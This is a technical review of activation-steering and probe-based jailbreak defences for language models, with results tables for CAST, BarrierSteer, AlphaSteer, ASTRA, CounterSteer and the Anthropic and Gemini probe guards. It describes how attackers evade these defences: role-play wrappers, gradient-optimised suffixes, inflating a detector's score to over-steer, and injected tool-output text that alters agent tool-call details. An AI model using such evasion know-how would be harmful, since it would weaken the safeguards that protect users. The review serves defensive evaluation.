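On Mistral, doubling the steering strength from 2 to 4 removed almost all the protection. Part of the rise in harmful answers comes from broken text, which a judge may count as harmful because it is not a refusal. But incoherence cannot explain most of the rise at strength 3, where only 11 of the 100 replies were incoherent. Even if the judge counted all 11 as harmful, at least 67 of the harmful answers were coherent. At strength 4, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 27. The coherence check looks for repetition, so some answers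 that passed it may still have been useless.

On Llama, by contrast, attack success stayed at 3% or less at steering strengths of 1 and above, although its output also degraded at high strengths. The strength at which steering starts to fail therefore has to be measured for each model.

Incoherent output can also look like a backfire. When Bosco and Srinivasan ran their own version of CAST on Falcon-Mamba, attack success reached 100% under all three jailbreaks, compared with 81.5% to 98.0% without the control. But only about a tenth of the replies were coherent, so the control had mostly ruined the output. In a separate sweep of steering strength under prefix injection, attack success was 41.0% at strength 2 and 100.0% at strength 4.

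They trace this failure to the vector, which their version of CAST computes from the residual stream. They got better results by computing it from one layer's output before that output joins the stream. On Falcon-Mamba, attack success with such a vector was 6.0% whether they added it to the layer's output or to the residual stream.

The clearest case of steering backfiring is in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B. Bosco and Srinivasan computed a refusal vector from the model's residual stream and added it back there, setting its strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. Without steering, prefix injection succeeded on 36.7% of 60 prompts. Steering at a strength of 0.2 reduced this to 1.7%, but a strength of 0.3 raised it to 88.3%. At the higher strength, 98.3% of the replies were coherent, so the increase did not come from incoherent text being judged as compliance. The sample is small, but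 a change this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Persona attacks

A steering strength that works against one jailbreak can make another more successful. On Mistral, steering at strength 2 cut the success rate of prefix injection from 96.0% to 15.0%. The success rate of attacks that put the request into fiction fell only from 96.5% to 81.5%, and that of role-play attacks, which give the model a persona, rose from 63.5% to 78.0%. Each rate comes from 200 harmful prompts.

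Bosco and Srinivasan examined Falcon-Mamba's steered replies to find out why role-play attacks still succeeded 30.0% of the time. Of 200 replies, 169 opened with a disclaimer typical of a refusal, compared with 13 without steering. In 28 cases, the model then visibly changed course and complied. The vector made the model begin a refusal, but the persona in the prompt led it back to compliance as it continued writing.

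They suggest that the same thing happened on Mistral. This could explain why steering did not stop the attack, but not why more replies were harmful than without steering. The size of the increase is also uncertain, because in another of their tests on Mistral, role-play succeeded 86.0% of the time without steering, higher than either figure in this comparison.

They then tried to remove the persona directly. They computed a second direction from the difference that the role-play wrapper makes to a harmful prompt's activations, and suppressed it while adding the refusal vector. On Falcon-Mamba, steering at a single layer gave these results:

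| Steering | Role-play attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.5% |
| Add the refusal vector | 38.0% |
| Suppress the persona direction | 79.5% |
| Both | 17.5% |

The repair did not work on other architectures. On RWKV-6, the detector missed the persona wrapper, so it was bypassed to test the steering alone. The refusal vector lowered attack success from 19.0% to 8.0%, but suppressing the persona raised it to 77.5%, and combining the two gave 57.0%.

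On Zamba2, the persona attack never succeeded without steering. The refusal vector raised its success rate to 5.0% at strength 16 and to 26.7% at the lower strength of 12. Adding persona suppression at strength 16 gave a rate of 8.3%. Copying the repair from Falcon-Mamba would have made both of these models less safe against this attack.

### Longer answers

Most of these tests stopped each reply after 64 tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan repeated the main Falcon-Mamba test with replies of up to 256 tokens, on 200 prompts for each combination of jailbreak and strength:

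| Strength | Prefix injection: attack success | Role-play: attack success | Prefix injection: coherent replies | Role-play: coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 82.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 89.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 91.5% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 55.0% | 10.5% | 23.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 60.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At strength 4, which was chosen using the short replies, attack success rose from 5.0% in the short replies to 17.5% in the longer ones for prefix injection, and from 30.0% to 55.0% for role-play. Most of the text in the longer replies was also broken. No tested strength both stopped the attacks and kept the replies readable.

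The control adds its vector at every token the model generates, so a longer reply gives the damage more time to appear and the model more chances to drift from an opening disclaimer back to the request. An attacker could encourage either effect by asking for a long answer, without changing the detector's decision.

Weak steering may also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. At strength 2, the role-play jailbreak succeeded 9 percentage points more often than without steering, and almost all the replies were coherent. However, this result comes from one model and one jailbreak.

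### Vectors for other purposes that weaken refusal

A steering vector can weaken refusal even if it is unrelated to refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan tested a refusal vector on RWKV-6, with a random vector of the same strength as a control. The refusal vector lowered attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%, while the random vector raised it to 82.5%, and 97.5% of the replies under the random vector were coherent.

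Operators also steer models for reasons other than safety, such as changing their tone or stopping them from refusing harmless questions. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

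Steering usually changed attack success by less than 15 points on plain harmful requests, and by more under simple jailbreaks. But steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised attack success on plain requests from 4% to 42%, and a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%. The judge put incomprehensible replies in a separate category, so they should not account for these figures.

A trait's name is a poor predictor of how steering toward it affects attack success. Sycophancy tends to raise attack success, which is unsurprising because it makes a model more agreeable, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Li and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. Under prefix injection, it explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors on five of the models, but only 2% on the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

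Li and colleagues then removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the effect on safety by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model, whereas nearly all of it should have disappeared if the overlap were the whole cause. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the part they removed. The overlap may also partly reflect some other difference between the vectors. An operator can still use a vector's similarity to the refusal direction to spot that it is dangerous, but cannot make it safe by subtracting that one direction.

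*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) similarly finds that no single known direction reliably isolates the part of a steering vector that weakens safety, although that part is geometrically separable from the part that produces the wanted behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's steering vectors raised attack success for every behaviour and every type of jailbreak tested.

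Vectors that reduce over-refusal are a more direct threat, since they exist to make the model comply. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of building them on four models. The training examples included harmful requests paired with refusals, or an equivalent constraint, so that the vectors would leave proper refusals alone. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the unsteered model handled safely, and the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points:

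| Model | Plain requests, unsteered | Change | With jailbreaks, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | −10 to +1 | 55% | −30 to −19 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88% | −3 to +5 | 60% | −18 to −5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | −8 to +1 | 92% | −15 to −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92% | +4 | 60% | −16 to −10 |

Most of the vectors looked safe on plain harmful requests, but under jailbreaks every one made the model less safe, including those built with an explicit constraint to preserve refusal. Testing only on plain requests would have missed most of the loss of safety.

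Goyal and Daumé looked at the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B to find out why. A jailbreak moves a harmful request towards the region of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones.

AdaSteer's compliance vector has the same purpose, and the method adds more of it the more harmless a prompt looks. Goyal and Daumé's result suggests that a disguised request could benefit in two ways, since it would receive more of the vector and the vector might also affect it as it would a harmless request. AdaSteer is tuned on known jailbreaks, which should reduce the problem for those attacks, but Goyal and Daumé warn that such tuning may not carry over to new ones.

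### When the input can raise the strength

An attacker would normally try to keep the strength of input-conditioned steering low by hiding the harm in a request. The results on Mistral and Zamba2 suggest that an attacker could also make the request look more harmful to the detector, raising the strength until steering stops working.

This could work only if the strength keeps growing with the detector's score. The formulas for AlphaSteer's linear score, MERA's distance from a boundary and the ReLU version of DSAS have no upper limit. Suppose one of them steered a typical harmful prompt at Mistral's best strength of 2. A prompt that scored 50% higher would get a strength of 3, at which attack success on Mistral was 78%.

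The example combines one paper's formula with another's measurements. Bosco and Srinivasan set the steering strength by hand, so their results show what excessive steering does but not whether a prompt can cause it. An attacker who wants a useful answer would also have to get the strength into a fairly narrow range, above the level that produces refusals and below the level that destroys the text. On Zamba2 that range included 0.3 times the activation's length, but on Llama-3.1-8B no such range appeared in the test.

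With a single rule, CAST cannot overshoot in this way, because it adds either the full vector or nothing. A sigmoid gate and AdaSteer's clipping also limit the strength, but a limit that suits the tested cases may fail on others. On Mistral, a limit of 2 would have suited prefix injection but not role-play, and on Falcon-Mamba, the limit chosen for short replies broke long ones.

Raising the steering strength on a harmless request could cause incoherent replies as well as refusals. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered every prompt at strength 4, only 20.0% of Mistral's replies to harmless prompts and 53.3% of Llama's were coherent. If text planted in a document drove the strength that high, a summary of the document could be unreadable.

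## Adaptive steering tested by attackers who know how it works

BarrierSteer, AlphaSteer, ASTRA and the newer CounterSteer all report adaptive attacks on their own defences. The results range from almost complete protection to almost none, and some of the low attack success rates may reflect a weak search for attacks as much as a strong defence.

### BarrierSteer

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer with nine static attack methods and one adaptive attack. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column shows the best adaptive result among six rival defences:

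| Model | Static, undefended | Static, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, undefended | Adaptive, BarrierSteer | Adaptive, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50% | 0.00% | 70.00% | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19% | 0.83% | 74.00% | 19.60% | 66.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89% | 0.66% | 62.00% | 24.80% | 40.00% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06% | 1.28% | 72.00% | 1.60% | 2.00% |

The static results are almost the same on all four models, but the adaptive ones range from 1.6% to 53%. Gemma is by far the worst protected of the four, although it looks the best protected from the static results alone.

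The adaptive attack is also stronger when there is no defence, which accounts for part of the gap. Another part may come from the training data. Tran and colleagues trained the safety function on answers to the same nine static methods and held out only the requests, so the static test uses new requests but attack methods already seen in training. The adaptive attack was the only method tested that was not in the training data.

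Results for the competing defences show that performance against static attacks can be a poor guide to performance against adaptive ones. SaP, the most similar defence, also learns a safe region from the model's activations, but with flat boundaries. It lowered the success rate of static attacks on three of the four models, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 63% to 76% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

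Directional ablation beat BarrierSteer on Gemma, but it also cut accuracy on GSM8K math problems from 74% to 50% and raised refusals on XSTest from 28% to 43%. On Llama-2, a prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly did nearly as well as BarrierSteer, but it raised XSTest refusals from 42% to 68%.

### Raising the strength of the correction

Tran and colleagues repeated the tests at seven values of the steering strength α. On Qwen2-1.5B, stronger steering stopped most adaptive attacks but also made the model refuse most of XSTest's safe prompts. On Gemma-2-9B it did neither:

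| α | Qwen: adaptive attack success | Qwen: safe prompts refused | Gemma: adaptive attack success | Gemma: safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.0% | 27.6% | 70.0% | 28.0% |
| 0.001 | 56.8% | 28.0% | 66.0% | 33.0% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 73.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% | 32.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | 69.7% | 64.0% | 33.8% |
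| 0.5 | 9.3% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.0 | 2.67% | 76.9% | 67.0% | 34.2% |

For Qwen, α = 0.01 is a reasonable compromise because it more than halves the success rate of adaptive attacks while raising over-refusal by about two points. Higher values have severe side effects. Ministral-8B also degrades sharply, but at a higher strength. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks from 19.6% to 11.3%, but XSTest refusals rose from 21% to 68% and GSM8K accuracy fell from 63% to 10%.

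The Gemma results are consistent with the attack evading the detector, because BarrierSteer doesn't correct activations it classifies as safe, however high the steering strength. Alternatively, BarrierSteer may apply a correction, but in a direction that doesn't help. Counting how often it applied a correction during successful attacks would distinguish these explanations.

Gemma's figure of 53% is also the least certain in the main results, with a standard deviation of 23 points over five runs. A separate experiment repeated Gemma's α = 0.2 setting and measured 54% instead of 64%, so the ups and downs in that column are probably noise.

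The models are also hard to compare because their main results appear to use different steering strengths. The paper's text gives α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 match the α = 0.1 rows of its strength tests, and only Qwen's match α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama-2, so a reader who used the α given in the text would get much weaker protection on these models than the main results suggest.

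### AlphaSteer and the difficulty of the search

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B with a white-box attack, meaning one with full access to the model and the defence. The attack was GCG, an automated search that uses gradients to choose the tokens of a suffix. The search tries to lower its loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin a compliant answer. After 200 steps the results were:

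| Defence | Attacks resisted | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 95.5% | 1.78 |

Sheng and colleagues say AlphaSteer's dynamic steering forces the attack to deal with "a more complex geometry" than one fixed direction does. The attack's search then converges more slowly and ends with a higher loss.

Successful attacks can be common even when searching for them is slow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this point well known in 2018, when they broke several defences for image classifiers that had seemed strong mainly because they obstructed the attacker's gradients. Some added randomness, and others included steps that gradients could not pass through. The harmful inputs still existed, and a search that worked around the obstruction found them.

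AlphaSteer's steering term is linear in the activation, so an attacker can compute its gradients exactly, and it does not obstruct gradients in either of these ways. The geometric explanation is also doubtful, because AlphaSteer always steers along the same refusal vector.

This makes AlphaSteer's lead over the fixed vector puzzling. Its score is meant to be about 1 on harmful prompts, which gives the same push as the fixed vector at equal strength. A suffix that overcomes the fixed vector should usually overcome AlphaSteer too, unless it raises AlphaSteer's score well above 1. Sheng and colleagues' account of the test does not give the fixed vector's strength, so it may also have been weaker. Testing AlphaSteer against the suffixes that beat the fixed vector would take little compute and would help show whether the search missed better suffixes.

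Other results also suggest that the search was weak. It failed on 57.5% of requests even with no defence in place. If the loss is the usual average per token, a loss of 1.28 means the undefended model gave each token of the target answer a typical probability of only about 28%. AlphaSteer's 1.78 corresponds to about 17%, and none of the three searches was close to finishing.

In Sheng and colleagues' static test, GCG suffixes succeeded 3% of the time against AlphaSteer on this model. Full knowledge of the defence raised the attacker's success rate by only 1.5 points, to 4.5%. Static cipher prompts, which need no gradients, succeeded 37% of the time, so an informed attacker could do far better than 4.5% by using a cipher. This comparison does not prove that AlphaSteer obstructs gradients, because ciphers are a different kind of attack and also worked better on the undefended model.

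A small drop in steering strength can also remove much of AlphaSteer's protection. Sheng and colleagues tested it on FlipAttack, a set of static attacks that scramble the characters or words of a request. At the default strength of 0.5, the model resisted 84% of attacks of one variant and 99% of another. At 0.45, it resisted 18% and 49%. The push is the strength multiplied by the score, so an attacker who lowered the score by a tenth at every steered layer would weaken the push as much as this change in strength did. The test changed the strength, not the score, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to lower the score that much with text.

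### Attacks through images

An attacker can search more easily over images than over text, because they can adjust each pixel by a small amount and follow the gradient closely instead of having to replace whole tokens. A failed attack on images is therefore less likely to result from a poor search, which makes it better evidence that the defence is strong.

In their adaptive test of ASTRA, the projection-based defence for models that accept images, Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the model's weights, the steering vector, the average activation and the steering strength. The attacker then optimised 30 images against the defended model. They repeated this for three limits on how far a pixel could change and once without a limit. The table gives the range of jailbreak success over the four settings:

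| Model | No defence | ASTRA, static attack | ASTRA, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 45–54% | 9–15% | 14–25% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67–76% | 5–18% | 58–69% |

On MiniGPT-4, the defence kept most of its effect against adaptive images. The defended model complied with no more than 25% of the harmful requests, which was the undefended model's rate with ordinary photographs. On LLaVA-v1.5, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 52–56% to 30–35%, stopping about two fifths of those that would otherwise have worked.

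The protection nearly disappeared on Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues conclude that ASTRA remains robust in most cases, which overstates this result. The defence did better in their other test on the same model, which used prompts that tend to draw out toxic language. The average toxicity score under adaptive attack was 9% to 25%, compared with 51% to 56% without the defence. A defence can therefore work against one kind of harm and fail against another on the same model.

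The test does not show which part of ASTRA failed on Qwen2-VL. The images may have lowered the cosine that sets the steering strength, or they may have overcome the steering at full strength. The static results also somewhat overstate how well the defence works, because Wang and colleagues built each steering vector from adversarial images with the same limit on pixel changes as the test images.

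There are also reports that adaptive attacks break AdaSteer.

### CounterSteer, which has no detector to deceive

Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, describes a defence for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program. It protects against instructions hidden in the data these tools return. A web page might, for instance, contain text telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. CounterSteer subtracts a vector associated with following such instructions from the activations of every token in a tool's output:

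h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of activations along it, and α is a fixed strength. The last step restores the activation's original length. The formula doesn't check whether the text is malicious, so CounterSteer is always-on steering limited to one part of the input. It belongs in this comparison because it omits that check, which attackers fooled in many of the earlier tests.

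The input still has some influence on how far the edit turns an activation, because longer activations turn less. If h is at right angles to d, the edit turns it by an angle whose tangent is ασ/‖h‖. Russinovich tried to exploit this with text that lengthens the activations of the hidden instructions, but the best text lengthened them by only about 1%. Artificially weakening the edit, as if the activations were 25% longer, let some attacks succeed again.

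Russinovich tested five open models but ran the most thorough attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b:

| Attack on gpt-oss-20b | Success, undefended | Success, CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of successful texts from a public contest | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| AutoDojo, which rewrites its text over six rounds | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Suffixes optimised on a rebuilt copy of the vector | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
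| Suffixes optimised on the exact vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| Best of 24 wordings, to trigger an unwanted tool call | Not tested | 3 of 18 |
| Best of 24 wordings, to change a detail of a wanted call | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The contest replay is large but static, because the contestants wrote their texts against other systems. AutoDojo is better evidence because it adapts to the defended agent. Its fixed starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and rewriting them added only 2.8 points. The same rewriting added about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defenses, so it can strengthen attacks. Attack success fell by a similar proportion on Qwen3-30B, from 73.0% to 18.8%, but only from 37.7% to 30.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

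The results for the exact vector are harder to interpret. Only 2 of the 52 attacks worked, but the optimised suffixes did not help on the undefended model either. There, 26 of 52 attacks succeeded without a suffix and 22 with one. The suffixes may have been specific to the defended model, or the search may have been poor. When Russinovich aimed gradient attacks at details of tool calls, they never did better than the plain hidden instruction. Russinovich attributes this to a limit of the attack and does not treat it as proof of robustness.

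CounterSteer also gives a rough comparison with gated controls. In AGRI, a rival defense, a probe decides when to insert a warning into the model's reasoning. AutoDojo's success rate against AGRI was 14.3% on gpt-oss-20b, slightly lower than against CounterSteer, but 41.1% on Qwen3-30B, more than twice the rate against CounterSteer. The probe often triggered correctly, but the model followed the hidden instruction despite the warning. Russinovich built this version of AGRI from its published description, and its designers might get better results. Russinovich also mentions a pilot in which AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector, but gives no figures.

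### The attack that CounterSteer does not stop

CounterSteer's main weakness is parameter manipulation, in which the agent makes the tool call the user wanted but with a detail chosen by the attacker, such as the address that receives an email. The search over 24 wordings found one that worked for 13 of the 18 test cases. Some of the most successful wordings were mild corrections, which do not resemble the instructions claiming authority that Russinovich mainly used to build the vector.

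The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a successful attack. The figure of 13 includes any manipulation of the targeted detail. If the attacker's exact text has to arrive, CounterSteer failed in 1 case and the undefended model failed in 3.

Probes gave a possible reason for the weakness. They barely beat chance at predicting from the hidden instruction whether the model would adopt the attacker's detail (AUROC 0.527), but scored 0.82 to 0.90 where the model wrote the detail into its call. The model seems to copy the instruction into its reasoning first and adopt it later, after CounterSteer has finished acting. Continuing to steer while the model wrote barely helped. The search still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases, and on a separate set successful attacks fell from 5 to 4 of 65.

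Another group of attacks contains no instruction. In AutoDojo's banking tasks, where the user asks the agent to pay whatever a document lists, the text that succeeds is a false item on a bill. Attacks succeeded in 46% of these tests with CounterSteer in place. A vector that suppresses instructions has none to suppress in these cases, which Russinovich treats as outside the defence's scope.

Russinovich does not claim that CounterSteer can withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it. Some attacks on the exact vector succeeded, and the tests used replays and automated searches rather than a live team of human attackers. They did not include text optimised to have a small component along the fixed direction d, which is the obvious way to exploit it, and they ran AutoDojo for at most six rounds. Russinovich also cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers with larger budgets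 routinely broke defences of this kind.

Steering also made the agent worse at ordinary tasks. On gpt-oss-20b it kept 94.4% of its performance, and no steering strength that clearly improved security kept more than 95%. When Russinovich placed exam questions inside the steered text, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 10.8 points and compliance with formatting instructions fell by 15.2. Random vectors of the same size reduced the agent's performance on ordinary tasks at least as much, so much of the loss seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

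### What a convincing test needs

For a control with a detector, the attack has to target the detector and the push together. The gate-aware attack on Mistral-7B targeted only the push and lowered the detector's scores by luck. Running gradients through the whole control may not be enough, because some gates pass little or no gradient to the detector. An on-off gate such as CAST's has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold. A sigmoid gate with value g has a slope of g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at g = 0.999. A search that starts with the gate almost fully open therefore gets little information about how to close it. Testers can avoid this problem by including the detector's raw score among the attack's targets.

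A failed search is also evidence for the defense only if the search was strong. One check is to run it on the undefended model, where it should succeed on nearly every request. Another is to keep adding steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising. Gradient-free attacks belong in the same test, since an informed attacker would use whichever attack works best. Testing only a few requests leaves the success rate uncertain. The 0 of 12 in Russinovich's test is compatible with a true success rate of up to 24%, and the 2 of 52 with anything from 1% to 13%.

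Relying on a single judge weakens such a test, particularly if the defence was trained on that judge's labels. Tran and colleagues used the same classifier to label BarrierSteer's training data and to score the attacks. If that classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the defence learns to allow it and the test counts it as safe. A second judge not used in training could catch this, with human raters deciding the cases where the two disagree.

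Testers should check whether the replies to the attacks themselves are coherent. When stronger steering cut Ministral's accuracy on mathematics to 10%, attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the model could no longer write a useful answer to anything. Russinovich guards against a related problem by rejecting any setting where the agent stops acting more often than it did without the defence.

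Papers should measure over-refusal and attack success at the same setting. Otherwise, a paper could report the best figure from each end of a strength sweep, a combination no user could get. On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer's lowest adaptive attack success rate (1.3%) and lowest over-refusal rate (28.0%) come from strengths that differ by a factor of 300.

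## Activation-based guards that block a response

A blocking guard can use the same kind of detector as input-conditioned steering. When the detector triggers, the guard stops the answer, replaces it with a fixed refusal, or sends the conversation to a stronger classifier. It doesn't change the model's activations, so it avoids the risk that steering will be too weak or backfire.

An attacker who evades the detector still faces only the unguarded model. The success rate against a guarded model is

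attack success = (success without the guard) × (share of the successful attacks that the detector misses)

The second factor counts only attacks that work, which excludes most uses of the persona wrapper that evaded the detector on RWKV-6.

### Blocking and steering on the same signal

Bosco and Srinivasan gave two controls the same detector and threshold. One replaced the answer to every flagged prompt with a fixed refusal, and the other steered the model towards refusing. A keyword check scored the replies:

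| Control | Attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Steering | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

The fixed refusal raised over-refusal on OR-Bench by 15 points, less than the detector's 21% false alarm rate, because the model would have refused some of the flagged prompts anyway. Steering raised it slightly less because it made the model refuse only 94% of the flagged prompts. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of 80 prompts. If that was the sample size, the two controls differ by a single prompt.

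Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that steering matches a fixed refusal but does not beat it. In their main test on Falcon-Mamba, however, steering did worse. The detector triggered on every harmful prompt, so a fixed refusal would have stopped every attack, but some got past the steering, including 30.0% of the role-plays. With a fixed refusal, operators also don't have to set a steering strength for each model.

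Steering may still be useful where stopping the answer would do harm. Russinovich's CounterSteer, for example, suppresses instructions hidden in a web page while the agent continues the user's task. If a guard blocked the agent instead, anyone who planted such an instruction could stop the task. A steered model can also explain why it is refusing the specific request, or answer despite a false alarm, though in the OR-Bench test it did so for only about 6% of the flagged prompts.

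### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor checked requests and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having the model answer in a code that could be understood only alongside the request. The new system therefore scores each answer together with its request while the model is still writing.

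Such disguises make the model less accurate, so its answers are less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%. The gap between the two suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The first stage of the new system is a linear probe. It takes the activations from all the model's layers, joined into one long vector, and computes a score for each token. A running average then combines the scores:

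mₜ = βsₜ + (1 − β)mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of the current token, mₜ the average so far, and β the weight of the newest token. Suppose β is 0.1 and the average is −4. One token with a score of 8 raises it only to −2.8, but ten in a row raise it to about 3.8. Older scores count for less with each new token, so a long harmless opening dilutes a later harmful passage less than it would in an average over the whole text.

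Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most of the weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores highest, so the probe is not penalized for rating a harmless opening as harmless. Training still heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

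A probe of this kind adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. On Gemma 3 27B it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, and probes on fewer layers missed more. The 1.4% figure may be too low, because an attack counted as stopped even if the probe triggered only after some harmful text had appeared. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

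When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This one works from the text. The final score combines the two:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system ran on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a guard's decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about 110 exchanges escalated for every one flagged. The probe's threshold can be this low because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't block the response. To avoid the second classifier, an attacker has to lower the probe's score to the level of the other 94.5% of traffic.

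Paid red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
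| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last system clearly uses less compute, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the two text classifiers, the expected number of vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and a count of one or none would occur about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, such a low count would occur about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

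The last system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. No attack in the paid programme did so against the two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme found attacks that did, using automated tools and much effort. Hours of human work may also be a less useful measure now. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished an automated red-teaming system in October 2026. Its goal was for the system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme together. The comparison covered biological weapons classifiers.

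### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The probes that Kramár and colleagues trained for Gemini 2.5 Flash look for help with cyberattacks. They score only the prompt, and they use activations from one layer near the middle of the model. In the design chosen for further tests, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation. The probe then computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

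score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Each token has a value vⱼ and a weight αⱼ, both computed from its activation. Ten sets of learned weights work side by side.

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question, because attacks are rare and nearly all users are harmless. They compared the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which they prompted to classify the same texts:

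| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Plain attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

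The probe did better on published jailbreaks and on harmless prompts about security, and the language model did better when the intent emerged from a conversation or a story. Kramár and colleagues call the story test adaptive red-teaming, but it is closer to what this report calls a static attack, because the model that wrote the stories got no feedback from the probe. An earlier version refined its attacks with feedback on whether they had succeeded, but did no better than writing each story once.

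The cascade runs a cheap detector first and sends a prompt to a more expensive language model only if its score falls between two thresholds. Prompts below the lower threshold pass, and those above the upper one are flagged. When about 8% of prompts went on to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

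### Tests with attackers who target the detector

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (June 2026) tests four detectors that use a model's internal signals. For each detector, an attacker with full knowledge optimised a suffix both to get a compliant answer and to lower that detector's score. The thresholds allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary harmless prompts.

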